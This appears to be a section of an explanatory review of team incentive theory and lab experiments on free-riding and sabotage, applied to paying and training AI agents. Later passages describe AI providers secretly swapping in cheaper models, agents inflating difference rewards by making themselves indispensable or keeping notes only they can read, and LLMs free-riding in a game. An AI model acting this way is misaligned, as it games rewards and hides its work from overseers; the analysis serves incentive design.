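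Suppose each project in the example can produce at most 50, and each investor now pays a fee of 50 times the share it keeps. This makes a large share expensive, so the manager's share rises to about 64 percent and the guaranteed output to 61. But the investors can count on only about 3.9 in total, compared with 25 if they act together. The outcome is more efficient when the manager's payoff is counted, but the investors would still gain from coordinating. Without limited liability, each investor would sell its project to the manager for a fixed price, as a principal with one agent would.

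Marku and colleagues apply the same model to two countries that tax one multinational company. The robust tax is a constant share of the company's worldwide profit after deducting the tax it pays to the other country. Governments can see at least some of a company's foreign profits, but many payers know nothing about the agent's other work. People who sell their homes through the same estate agent, for example, base the commission only on their own sale. Such a payer's best reply is to offer the agent a share of the output of the payer's own project. The agent's pay then no longer depends on the combined output alone, and if the rates differ, the agent has a reason to favour the client who pays the higher rate.

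## Experiments on shared and competitive rewards

The theory's guarantees depend on agents saving effort when others bear most of the loss and harming one another when their pay rewards it. Economists have looked for both behaviours in experiments, usually with students who earn cash for their decisions. In most of these experiments, the researchers decide in advance what participants can do and explain it to everyone. This lets them measure how strongly people respond to a pay scheme, but not how far results would fall if people had options that nobody had listed, so none of these experiments tests a guarantee.

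### Effort under equal shares

*Productivity Under Group Incentives* (Nalbantian and Schotter, 1997) reports the closest laboratory counterpart to Holmstrom's partnership. Its subjects were 408 paid students at New York University, nearly all of whom worked in anonymous groups of six. In each of 25 rounds, every member privately chose an effort e between 0 and 100, at a personal cost of e²/100. The group's output was the sum of the six efforts plus a random number between −40 and 40, and each unit sold for 1.5. Members saw their own effort and the group's output, but not the others' efforts.

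Under equal sharing, each extra unit of effort earns the group 1.5, and the member who supplies it receives a sixth of that, or 0.25. At effort e, an extra unit costs the member 2e/100, so a member who cares only about their own earnings chooses 12.5 whatever the others do. The group earns most if everybody chooses 75.

In the 33 groups that started with equal sharing, average effort fell from 34.9 in the first round to 18.6 in the last. The next table converts these efforts into surplus, assuming that all six members chose the average.

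| | Effort per member | Surplus of the group per round |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 75 | 338 |
| Students, round 1 | 34.9 | 241 |
| Students, round 25 | 18.6 | 147 |
| Members who care only about their own earnings | 12.5 | 103 |
| Guarantee of equal shares | | 56 |

The last row comes from the formula for virtual surplus. It is lower than the row above because the formula accounts for shortcuts, which the students did not have. The students free-rode more with practice, but never quite as much as self-interest predicts. The same pattern appears in experiments on public goods, where people decide how much to contribute to something the whole group shares. According to a survey that Nalbantian and Schotter cite, contributions typically start at about half of the best level and fall to about 11 percent.

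### Team targets and contests between teams

Nalbantian and Schotter also tried a version of Holmstrom's target bonus. The group divided all its revenue if output reached 450, and each member otherwise received a very low wage. Everyone choosing 75 is an equilibrium under this scheme. But because of the random number, the group would then miss the target half the time, and the researchers calculated that each member would net only about 3.5 per round. Members who all free-ride under equal sharing net about 17.

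After a group had missed the target often enough, its output usually collapsed. Adjusting for how the groups had started, effort in the last five rounds was about 17 points lower than under a scheme that set the target at the group's own recent average. Lowering the target or removing the random number did not make the scheme work.

The target bonus failed even though the members had no options unknown to the payer, because each had to rely on five others to take the same risk. Dai and Toikka's assumption that the agents play the best equilibrium for the principal looks optimistic for such contracts. It matters less for equal sharing in this experiment, where a self-interested member's best choice does not depend on what the others do.

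In the competition between teams, two groups of six each divided their own revenue equally, but the group with the lower output had to pay the other 360 (60 per member). Average effort was higher than under any of the schemes with targets, although it still fell short of 75. Results also varied less from group to group than under the target of 450.

A payment from the losers to the winners sets the two groups against each other, so the theory gives this scheme the lowest possible guarantee. The laboratory result does not contradict that, because students could only change how hard they worked and could not reduce the other group's output. Nalbantian and Schotter warn that relative pay can undermine cooperation where work groups depend on one another.

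Workers in a real firm have more ways to respond. In *Team Incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul ran a field experiment with fruit pickers who chose their own teammates. Rank incentives for the teams reduced average productivity by 14 percent, entirely because the least productive teams did worse. Adding a tournament raised average productivity by 24 percent. Both changes also led workers to team up with people of similar ability instead of with friends. The gain from the tournament is good evidence that competition can raise productivity in a workplace where workers' possible actions are not fixed in advance, though it may depend on teams having little ability to spoil each other's harvest.

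A group's past also affects how it responds to a new scheme. Groups whose effort had fallen to a low level under equal sharing started the next scheme with lower effort, and effort under a scheme was higher in nearly every round when that scheme came first. But groups that moved to equal sharing from a better scheme free-rode as much as other groups, however hard they had worked before.

Nalbantian and Schotter paid 30 other students individually, with random checks. A student earned 112.5, or 18.75 if a check found effort below 75. With a 70 percent chance of a check, a student who made no effort would earn about 47 on average, while one who made the required effort would net about 56. The median student chose an effort of 75. With a 30 percent chance, making no effort would earn about 84 on average, and students who had already worked under the 70 percent chance cut their effort almost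 to zero. Individual pay got the best effort here, but the checks were frequent and nobody could tamper with them.

### When rivals can do harm

In many workplaces, colleagues influence how a person's work is judged. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, built this into an experiment with 160 students. In sessions of eight, the students spent 30 minutes preparing letters by filling in names, printing, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Each student then counted the envelopes each of the others had finished and rated their quality between 0 and 1, as did an experimenter acting as supervisor. The researchers also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier to count and rate all the envelopes as a neutral measure.

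All students earned a piece rate of $1 for each envelope they completed, adjusted for quality. In the tournaments, the student with the highest adjusted output also won $25. In one tournament, only the supervisor's assessment counted. In the other, pay depended on the average of the supervisor's assessment and those of the seven colleagues, so a student could improve their chance of winning by understating everyone else's work.

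| Average per student | Piece rate | Tournament judged by the supervisor | Tournament judged partly by colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes finished | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Envelopes adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted envelopes credited by colleagues | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The prize raised adjusted output by about 1.2 envelopes when the supervisor alone judged the work. When colleagues also helped judge it, output was about 1.5 envelopes lower than with no prize. The evidence for each difference is only moderately strong, but the gap between the two tournaments is very unlikely to be due to chance.

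The students destroyed no envelopes, but they produced less because they expected their rivals to misreport their output. Only 60 percent of those in the second tournament expected accurate reports, compared with 88 percent of all students in the experiment. When Carpenter and colleagues controlled for this expectation, the loss of output disappeared. The suspicion was justified, since fewer than half of the counts in that tournament were correct, and in nine cases a student reported a rival's output as zero.

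Some students also earned a piece rate that depended on their colleagues' reports. They had nothing to gain by lying, and their behaviour did not differ significantly from that of students judged by the supervisor. If anything, colleagues under a piece rate were slightly generous to one another. This supports Lazear's case for individual bonuses, but it does not test the theoretical objection to them, because misreporting a colleague's envelopes did not reduce anyone's work.

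In the tournament judged by the supervisor, colleagues' reports had no effect on anyone's earnings, yet students still understated each other's output by almost one envelope, nearly half as much as in the tournament where the reports counted. Competing for a prize apparently made people less fair even when they gained nothing by it. This result does not fit a theory in which agents respond only to pay and cost.

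The prize was also expensive when it worked. The payer spent $25 on the prize and $9.40 on piece rates to get about 9.4 extra envelopes from eight students. To break even, the payer would need each extra envelope to be worth about $3.70.

### Larger prizes, more effort and more sabotage

Students stuffing envelopes differ in skill, and nobody can observe how hard they find the work. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, therefore used a more abstract task where participants chose numbers for effort and sabotage at known costs. They recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt and put them in groups of one principal and three agents that stayed together for 30 rounds.

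In each round the principal chose a total wage of 300 or 600 and a prize spread, the difference between what the best agent and the other two would receive. Each agent then chose an effort e between 0 and 100, which cost e²/70, and a level of sabotage s between 0 and 50, which cost s²/20 and reduced the output of both rivals by s. The agent with the highest output after a random shock won the larger wage.

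The next table shows how much each quantity rose compared with equal wages. The predictions assume that agents care only about their own earnings.

| Prize spread | Effort, predicted | Effort, observed | Sabotage, predicted | Sabotage, observed | Output, predicted | Output, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 7.1 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 | −1.5 |
| 96 | 28 | 13.4 | 8 | 5.3 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 144 | 42 | 17.6 | 12 | 6.4 | 18 | 4.9 |
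| 192 | 56 | 20.9 | 16 | 8.2 | 24 | 4.7 |

With the largest prize spread, each agent increased effort by about 21 but lost about 8 to sabotage by each of two rivals, so output rose by less than 5. That gain might be due to chance.

The first row of the table casts some doubt on Lazear's case for small pay differences. The smallest spread produced more than half as much extra sabotage as the largest, but only a third as much extra effort. In this experiment, a principal who worried about sabotage would have done better to drop the prize than to shrink it.

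Output did not collapse as it does in the theoretical tournament, partly because sabotage was costly. The first units of sabotage were almost free, but each further unit cost more than the one before. Harbring and Irlenbusch made sabotage costlier than effort because a real saboteur has to hide it. The theory's worst case removes that cost, so the experiment cannot show what agents would do if sabotage were free.

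Agents also responded to how much they were paid in total. When the principal chose the higher wage, effort rose by about 9, whatever the spread, and sabotage stayed the same. Harbring and Irlenbusch interpret this as gratitude that agents express in the one way that does not reduce their own chance of winning. On average, the higher wage cost the principal 90 and produced extra output worth about 71.

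Principals seem to have understood the danger of sabotage. They offered a tournament about 59 percent of the time when agents could sabotage, compared with about 85 percent in a separate treatment without sabotage, where they most often chose the largest spread.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory because saboteurs hide what they do. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe two studies. In a survey of Australian workers, Drago and Garvey (1998) found that colleagues help each other less where promotion incentives are strong. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2006) examined a change in football's rules that gave teams more reason to win. Carpenter and colleagues summarize the result as more effort to score and more dirty play, with no net change in goals. Both results are consistent with the laboratory findings, but the survey relies on workers' answers to a sensitive question, and the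 football study has to use shots and yellow cards as proxies for effort and sabotage.

### What changes when agents can talk

In their main treatment, Harbring and Irlenbusch used neutral language and asked agents to choose two numbers. In another, they described the participants as an employer and employees and called the second number "sabotage". Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1, although the payoffs were identical. A payer can rely on agents' reluctance to do wrong only if they recognise an action as wrong, which may be harder when nobody has named it.

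A third treatment, in which all four members of a group could send messages to the whole group, had a larger effect.

| Average per agent | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 34.3 | 43.6 |
| Sabotage | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| Output | 15.4 | 34.7 |
| Rounds in which the principal offered equal wages | 29% | 60% |

Many groups agreed that the principal would pay a high, equal wage and the agents would work hard in return. Both sides earned more than without messages. The benefit depended on the prospect of further rounds, since messages no longer affected effort or sabotage in the last one.

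The researchers saw no sign that agents agreed to rest and take turns winning, even when they could send messages. But the principal read every message, so the experiment is weak evidence against collusion among agents who can communicate privately.

### Shared pay and the fear of letting a partner down

*Letting Down the Team?* (Babcock, Bedard and colleagues, 2014) studied what happens when people know who their teammates are, which Nalbantian and Schotter's students did not. The researchers offered 1,093 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, $2 a visit, for up to four visits, to use a study room in the library over two weeks. They offered some of the students, chosen at random, another $25 for coming at least four times. For some, this bonus depended only on their own visits. Others received it only if a partner also came at least four times, and the partner was either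 a classmate they had just met or someone whose name they never learned.

The joint bonus resembles the one Kambhampati finds best for independent agents, except that it was no larger than the individual bonus. Since 54 percent of the known partners came fewer than four times, students who cared only about money should have come less often under the joint bonus.

| Condition for the $25 bonus | Extra visits compared with no bonus | Payer's cost per visit |
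|---|---|---|
| Own visits | 0.9 | $6.86 |
| Own visits and those of a known partner | 1.3 | $4.87 |
| Own visits and those of an unknown partner | 0.3 | $2.90 |

The joint bonus was indeed weaker than the individual one when the partner was unknown, but stronger when the partner was known. With a known partner it was also cheaper, because students who came four times earned no bonus if their partner did not. About four in ten of the students who reached the target with a known partner missed the bonus for this reason. Kambhampati's argument for joint bonuses relies on the same saving, but the experiment does not test the worst case that the argument addresses.

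Babcock and colleagues attribute the extra visits mainly to guilt or social pressure. Among students who came at least four times and answered a later survey, 55 percent of those with a known partner said they had not wanted to disappoint the partner, compared with 28 percent of those with an unknown partner. Few pairs went to the study room together, so having company explains little of the effect.

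The researchers also estimated how much weight students gave to a partner's bonus. Students with a known partner behaved as if the partner's $25 counted about 1.7 times as much as their own. For students with an unknown partner, the researchers could not rule out a weight of zero.

By the same reasoning, a member of one of the anonymous groups of six who counted each teammate's dollar as a fraction w of their own would act as if their share of revenue were (1 + 5w)/6. The students' average effort fits a w of about 0.36 in the first round and about 0.10 in the last, though some of the early effort may have come from confusion. If even a weight of 0.10 persisted when members had unlisted shortcuts, equal shares would guarantee a surplus of about 84 instead of 56.

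In a similar experiment with 364 students, Babcock and colleagues offered bonuses for going to the gym. Students went 2.1 times on average without a bonus, 3.8 times with an individual one and 4.2 times with a joint one. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. Students who had not been to the gym in the previous week benefited most from a partner who had, making about 1.5 more visits than similar students with an individual bonus, but this comparison uses only a small part of the sample.

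With these bonuses, students could not free-ride in the usual sense, because anyone who skipped visits lost the whole bonus. The experiments also lasted only two weeks, and the researchers note that people who learn over time that a partner is unreliable may stop trying.

### Equal sharing compared with individual pay

Equal sharing allows free-riding. Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, compared it with two other ways to divide a pair's earnings. They recruited 248 students at Zhejiang University and first measured how many on-screen sliders each could move to the exact midpoint with a mouse. They then paired the students at random and assigned each pair one of the three rules. Under equal sharing, each member received half of the pair's earnings. Under a piece rate, each received what they had earned, and under winner-takes-all, the better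 performer received everything. Some pairs were paid only if they reached a team threshold. Members worked separately for four minutes, but each could see the other's score as it changed.

Pairs with equal sharing produced significantly more than pairs with winner-takes-all, and at least as much as pairs with a piece rate. The difference came from the less able member of each pair, who worked harder under equal sharing. Freeman and colleagues argue that weaker performers feel guilty about benefiting from a stronger partner's work. The threshold made no clear difference overall.

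This result is striking because the scheme gives each member only half of what they produce. The slider task may exaggerate it, since other studies suggest that people's output in this task responds little to money. If students move sliders at nearly the same speed for half the pay, the experiment will show little free-riding. Winner-takes-all also did badly, even though participants had no opportunity to sabotage each other.

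The pairs were anonymous, like Babcock's unknown partners, but each member's score was visible. In Nalbantian and Schotter's groups, members were anonymous and could not see who had done what, and they clearly free-rode. The results probably differ because shared pay works best when somebody will notice who fell short. Team size matters too, since a member of a pair bears half of any loss and a member of a group of six only a sixth. The studies differ in too many other ways to separate the effect of visibility from that of team size.

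Longer-term evidence from a factory also favours shared pay. *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity* (Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan, 2003) studies a garment plant that moved from individual to group piece rates over three years. Productivity rose by 14 percent on average. The first teams gained most, and teams with a wider mix of abilities did better than others with the same average ability. The most productive workers tended to join first, and often earned less as a result.

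The plant changed both how people worked and how it paid them. Team members could teach and help one another, which the laboratory tasks mostly ruled out. But the plant did not assign workers to teams at random, so some of the gain may have come from who joined and when. Nalbantian and Schotter similarly point out that most field studies of group incentives report gains without fully controlling for other explanations.

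### The pay that people choose

People may prefer a scheme under which they produce less. Babcock and colleagues let some students choose between the individual bonus and the joint bonus before they knew who their partner would be, and 97 percent chose the individual one. The researchers take this as a sign that people work for a partner to avoid guilt and would rather not be in a position to feel it, since students who cared about a partner's success might have welcomed the joint bonus.

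Letting students choose their bonus also led them to make about 0.5 more visits than students whom the researchers assigned to the individual bonus. Differences between the people who chose each bonus cannot explain this, since almost everybody made the same choice.

Freeman and colleagues told their pairs how each scheme had performed, then let them discuss it in an online chat and switch schemes if both agreed. Almost all pairs with winner-takes-all abandoned it. Most participants chose the piece rate, although it had not been the most productive scheme. Pairs that faced a team threshold talked more about cooperation and were more inclined to choose equal sharing.

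A payer who wants shared pay may therefore have to impose it or offer something extra so that people accept it. The theory with no minimum payoff for the agents leaves out this problem.

### When a team member sets the terms

Boosey, Isaac and Ramalingam (2022), in *Limiting the Leader*, studied leaders who, like the supervisors in the theory, could keep money that might have motivated others. Teams of four played 20 rounds. Each round, every member received 20 units of money to keep or invest in a joint project that increased the value of the investment. Normally, members split the revenue equally, so each had a reason to free-ride.

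A randomly chosen member led the team. Before anyone invested, the leader could switch the team to dividing revenue in proportion to each member's investment, which makes investing everything worthwhile. The leader could also announce an amount to take out of the revenue before the team divided it.

Investment was significantly higher under proportional sharing. When leaders could switch to it for free, just under half brought their teams close to full investment. These leaders used proportional sharing nearly all the time and took a modest amount for themselves. The others took too much or switched too rarely. When the switch cost 20, fewer than a quarter succeeded, mainly because many rarely paid for it. In teams without a leader, where the switch happened automatically once revenue covered its cost, investment rose quickly towards the maximum.

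Although proportional sharing is not aligned, it worked in this experiment because the computer recorded every investment correctly and nobody could claim someone else's investment as their own. When Carpenter and colleagues gave competitors a way to influence the record, the competitors used it, and production fell.

The leaders' failures also suggest a limit on how much a payer can keep. When a leader took more than the other members seemed to consider fair, those members' investment collapsed. In the theory, agents accept any contract that leaves them better off than their alternatives, and the payer's share matters only because it reduces theirs. Real people may also work less for a payer who seems greedy. Boosey and colleagues report that teams studied by Drouvelis and co-authors (2017) produced more when a leader divided the output, but nearly all of the gain went to the leader. When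 the members of such teams could decide how much of the revenue the leader controlled, they usually allowed less than half.

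## What the theory suggests for rewarding many AI agents

The people in these experiments responded to guilt, suspicion and fairness as well as to money. AI agents may lack these reactions. A more basic difference is that somebody else may own, copy, retrain or switch off an AI agent, so it is not obvious who receives the pay. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that agents built on large language models (AI systems trained to read and write text) usually exist for only one task, so penalties aimed at the agent itself do not apply.

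To use the theory, a principal has to know whose choices a payment influences and what the payment costs. The answers are different for agents that separate owners hire out for money, copies of one model that a single owner runs, and agents that a developer trains with a numerical reward. Dai and Toikka do not discuss AI, so applying their results to any of these cases is an extrapolation.

### Separately owned agents hired for money

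If a firm hires AI agents from other companies, those companies are the agents in the economic sense, because they receive the money, pay for computing and decide how their software works. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) uses this mapping, with the user as the principal and the provider as the agent. Each hidden action is a choice of AI model, and its cost is the computing power that model needs.

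Providers mostly charge by subscription or by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. For an agent that creates marketing content, Dütting and colleagues suggest basing pay on profit or audience engagement instead. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, explain that payment per token is a poor incentive because the provider gains by giving long-winded answers, reasoning at length about easy problems, or secretly using a cheaper model.

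They study a linear contract instead. The provider chooses a model and a number of tokens, and each further token improves the answer by less than the one before. If the better model costs more to start, the provider uses the cheaper model when its share is low and may switch when its share is higher. Sreenivas and Larson fitted this account to six pairs of freely downloadable models answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simple learning algorithms for the two sides settled close to the predicted choices.

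Sreenivas and Larson assume the payer knows every model the provider might use. Carroll's one-agent formula shows what changes if there may be others. Suppose that, in Sreenivas and Larson's equation, the value of an answer approaches 100 as the provider spends more tokens, and the first tokens cost 4 percent of the value they add. The best share to pay the provider is then √0.04, or 20 percent. The provider produces 80 and the payer keeps 64. If the provider may have unknown models, this share guarantees the payer only about 38. A share of 31 percent guarantees about 42, the most any fixed share can, and still earns the payer 60 if there are no unknown models. The higher guarantee costs the payer little here, as in the earlier examples with adjustable effort, because the payer already has to discourage the provider from doing slightly less.

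When agents with different owners contribute to one result, Dai and Toikka's theorem applies almost directly. Each owner gets a fixed percentage of the value, and nobody earns more for outperforming another owner's agent. Unknown actions seem an even greater concern than in a human team, because an owner can replace a model overnight without telling the payer.

Fixed shares cannot make every team worthwhile. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a second agent is too expensive even if the payer knows everything. With the paper's numbers multiplied by 100, a success is worth 100 and working costs each agent 25. One agent alone succeeds half the time, and two succeed 75 percent of the time. If the other agent works, an agent's effort adds only 25 to the expected value, so it would need the entire value of a success to cover its cost, and two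 agents would need 200 percent of that value. The payer does best to hire one agent, offer it half of the value and keep an expected 25. The efforts of several AI agents that attempt the same problem separately may well overlap in this way.

### Credit and payment in agent markets

Researchers have proposed letting AI agents pay one another. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a principal learns by trial and error which series of contracts to offer an agent that is also learning. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues imagine markets of agents that build on one another's work. The researchers want credit for a result to pass back along the chain of agents that contributed to it, according to how useful each contribution was. They expect this to encourage good work and specialization, but warn that selfish agents may gain at the group's expense.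 They want reputation systems to make such behavior unprofitable in the long run.

Under Dai and Toikka's test, paying agents by their individual contributions does not align their interests, because one agent can gain by making another's contribution look like its own. The bonus for a project's named leader had the same flaw and guaranteed nothing. But Dai and Toikka's theorem covers a single encounter, so it does not account for reputation, which works over repeated encounters. Misaligned pay is also less dangerous if the buyer can check each agent's service separately and the agents cannot affect one another, as in Kambhampati's model. When agents edit and build on each other's work, percentage shares agreed in advance look safer than credit calculated afterwards.

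### Many copies of one model

A company that runs a thousand copies of a model receives one payment and bears the whole cost of computing, so to the payer it is one agent. The company gains nothing when one copy saves effort at another's expense, so the loss from free-riding disappears, as it does for a coalition. In the example with a value of 100 and costs of 9 and 16, the guaranteed surplus rises from 51 to 75.

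This holds only if the copies pursue the company's objective. Hammond and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two people rarely have exactly the same objectives, even on the same sports team, but designers can more easily give several AI agents identical goals.

Copies might avoid free-riding even if each cared only about its own pay. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near-identical opponent should cooperate, because it should expect the opponent to choose as it does. In the earlier example, ten agents each have a cost of 1 and together produce 100, and sharing the value equally guarantees nothing if they act alone. If they are copies, and each expects the other nine to take the same shortcut it does, each compares its saving of 1 with a tenth of the combined loss. It refuses if the ten shortcuts together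 destroy more than 10, so the surplus stays at 90 or above.

This is the same guarantee as for a coalition, but the copies don't need an enforceable agreement. The argument assumes that they have the same options and expect each other to reason alike, and decision theorists disagree about whether it is sound.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) offers some evidence on how models behave in such situations, using a text game built from Holmstrom's theory. Each of two agents can either answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and pay a fee to learn which of the other agent's options is dangerous. If the fee is below 0.30, both agents do better by paying and warning each other than by working alone. But once the fee exceeds 0.15, each would gain by leaving the other to pay.

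At a fee of 0.30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still bought the information in 70 percent of episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46 percent. A single decision-maker would be indifferent to buying at that fee, while separate self-interested agents should have stopped at a much lower one. Claude Fable 5 had almost stopped buying at 0.15. A payer therefore cannot assume that every model will treat a team's interests as its own.

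### Agents trained by reward

Developers also use scores as rewards. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores an agent's actions and adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. Unlike a higher wage, a higher score costs the developer nothing extra.

Dai and Toikka trace the loss from free-riding to the impossibility of promising the full value to every member of a team. With scores, a developer can do exactly that. If two agents produce 100, each can receive a reward of 100. Suppose each agent's reward is the whole value less the cost of its own action, such as the computing time it used. Every share in the formula for virtual surplus is then 1, so

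virtual surplus = E − c₁/1 − c₂/1 = 100 − 9 − 16 = 75.

Virtual surplus now equals true surplus. Whatever unknown actions the agents have, some equilibrium has a surplus of at least 75, compared with 51 when partners divide the value. The bound of 75 follows from Dai and Toikka's potential, although they do not derive it. The next table shows where the difference comes from.

| | Shares of 3/7 and 4/7 | Full value to each agent |
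|---|---|---|
| Largest loss of value agent 1 accepts to save 9 | 21 | 9 |
| Largest loss of value agent 2 accepts to save 16 | 28 | 16 |
| Value left after both losses | 51 | 75 |

An agent that bears the whole loss from a shortcut never takes one that destroys more than it saves. In the earlier example where two partners took shortcuts and produced 53, both would now keep working. If the other works, agent 1 nets 91 from working and 80 from the shortcut, and agent 2 nets 84 from working and 73 from the shortcut.

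Because reward in training costs the developer nothing, it can also support teams that no payer could afford. If working cost each agent 20 instead of 25 in the example with overlapping agents, two agents would produce a surplus of 35 and one alone only 30. But a payer would have to promise each agent 80 percent of the value, or 160 percent in total. A developer can instead train both agents with the full value as each one's reward.

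Owners with enough money could imitate this arrangement by paying to take part. Suppose the owners of the agents with costs of 9 and 16 each pay a fee of 80 and receive the full value of 100. They net 11 and 4, and the payer keeps 100 + 160 − 200 = 60. But if the value falls by 10, the payer saves 20 in payments and ends up 10 better off. The payer therefore has a reason to sabotage the project, which a developer handing out scores does not have.

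The developer still has to weigh the team's score correctly against the cost of computing. If a program divides the score by the number of agents but charges each agent in full for its computing time, the agents will free-ride again. If it doubles the score instead, they will compute too much, since each agent would spend up to 2 on computing to add 1 to the value.

### Learning from a common signal

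A common reward gives every agent the right incentive but little information about its own contribution to the result. Working out which actions caused a good or bad outcome is called the credit-assignment problem.

Suppose each of 100 agents chooses at random between a careful action, which adds 1 to the team's value, and a quick one, which adds nothing. The choices of the other 99 typically move the total up or down by about 5 from one run to the next, which hides an effect of 1. If an agent compares the average total in its careful runs with the average in its quick runs, it needs about 400 runs before the typical error in the comparison falls to half the effect. With 1,000 agents, it needs about 4,000. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods for teams of language-model agents, lists "credit diffusion"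 as a problem when every agent gets the same credit.

Difference rewards are one remedy. As *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains, they compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if a default had replaced the action:

difference reward = value of the actual outcome − value with this agent's action replaced by the default.

If the quick action is the default, a careful agent's difference reward is 1 and a quick agent's is 0, whatever the other 99 do. This removes the noise, but the developer has to find out what would have happened if each agent had taken the quick action. If that requires rerunning the task once for each agent, the developer needs one ordinary run and 100 reruns. That is about a quarter of the 400 runs needed under the common reward, a useful saving but far smaller than the noise-free signal might suggest.

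Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tried the idea on pairs of language-model agents. In each pair, a Thinker reasons about a mathematics problem and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. In their main comparison, this credit raised accuracy on one set of 500 problems by 1 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for all four models they trained. Results on other problem sets were mixed, and one model's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 45 percent. The method also made extra calls to the program that checks answers, so the comparison does not hold computation equal.

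Removing an agent can give a misleading baseline because the remaining agents are then in a situation they have never encountered. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which several agents report on parts of an X-ray image and another combines their reports. If one report is removed, the drop in quality depends partly on how well the combining agent works without it.

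Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, instead replace one message with others the same agent might have written, and rerun the task from that point. With four reruns per message, their ranking of alternative messages correlated at 0.69 with a more exact reference, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the values. The method requires a record of everything that influences later steps, so it offers no guarantee if an agent has changed something outside the record, such as a live website.

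Chen and colleagues find that the noise in each estimate depends on the number of reruns available for that decision, not on the number of agents. But when the budget is fixed, more decisions mean fewer reruns for each. Eight reruns split evenly over five decisions leave fewer than two per decision, which is too few to compare.

### Whether difference rewards keep interests aligned

The next example has a searcher and a checker, who can each be careful or careless. Careless work is the default.

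| | Team's value | Searcher's difference reward | Checker's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Only the searcher careful | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Only the checker careful | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Neither careful | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These rewards fail Dai and Toikka's test, since the searcher prefers the second row to the third and the checker prefers the reverse. Yet neither can gain by harming the team. An agent's own action doesn't affect the amount subtracted from its reward, which depends only on the default and on what the others do. So when an agent changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as the team's value. For instance, if the checker is careful, the searcher's care raises both the team's value and the searcher's reward by 70.

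If each agent also bears its own cost, the potential is again the true surplus, so the guarantee of 75 in the example with costs of 9 and 16 still holds. Dai and Toikka's theorem does not rule this out because their contracts depend only on the outcome, whereas a difference reward also depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In a related result for training, Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the baseline does not bias the direction of learning if the agent's actions cannot influence the baseline.

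Agents that can influence the baselines have a reason to make themselves indispensable. Suppose two agents can organize their work so that it is worth 100, or 90 if either drops out. Each then has a difference reward of 10. If they instead organize it so that it is worth 80, but nothing if either drops out, each has a difference reward of 80. Neither agent can gain by making this change alone, but both gain if they make it together. A single agent that acts twice and receives the sum of its difference rewards can also gain, by first storing its notes in a form that only it can read. A developer who compared teams by their total difference rewards would also choose the fragile one. A common reward avoids these problems, since each agent would get 100 from the first arrangement and 80 from the second.

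Difference rewards therefore suit training agents better than paying their owners. A training program can compute each action's baseline separately, but owners paid for their marginal contributions would have an incentive to design agents that others cannot do without.

### Hundreds or thousands of agents

Zhang reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents and its successor, K2.6, up to 300. Among separately owned agents, free-riding becomes severe in far smaller teams. When the owners bear equal costs, fixed shares guarantee a positive surplus only if the known value exceeds the total cost multiplied by the number of owners. The table shows the value required when each agent costs 1 to run.

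| Number of agents | One owner, or training with the full value | Five owners | A separate owner for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 300 | 300 | 1,500 | 90,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |

The number of independent owners matters much more than the number of agents. A payer who needs a thousand agents for one joint result would do well to buy them from a few suppliers, even if many unrelated owners offered slightly lower prices. A payer can also divide the work into parts and reward each part separately. If 1,000 separately owned agents work in 100 groups of ten, each group's work has to be worth more than 100, so the total value required falls from 1,000,000 to 10,000. But the groups must not be able to affect each other's results, or they may sabotage one another as individuals would.

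The requirement in the last column is for a worst case in which every agent has a shortcut that destroys a thousand times what it saves. This case is easier to imagine for AI agents than for people, because a thousand owners may all use the same model, so a shortcut that one agent finds may be available to all the others.

### An orchestrator and its sub-agents

Large systems usually have a hierarchy. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans a task, creates sub-agents during the work and combines their results. If one company owns the orchestrator and the sub-agents, the payer still deals with a single agent. But Sreenivas and Larson expect orchestrators to hand specialized sub-tasks to other agents in open markets, where the orchestrator and the agents it hires may have different interests.

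The orchestrator's owner then resembles the supervisor in Walton and Carroll's model, whose margin lowers the payer's guarantee. A swarm makes this harder because nobody knows in advance how many agents the payment has to motivate. If the owner receives 50 percent of the value and promises one sub-agent 20 percent of the value, it keeps 30 percent. Each further promise reduces its stake in the result.

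Part of the supervisor's problem is that she sees only the output. An orchestrator may be able to read everything a sub-agent wrote, so its owner could pay for careful work directly. But that record does not prove which model an outside provider used, which is one of the hidden choices Sreenivas and Larson describe.

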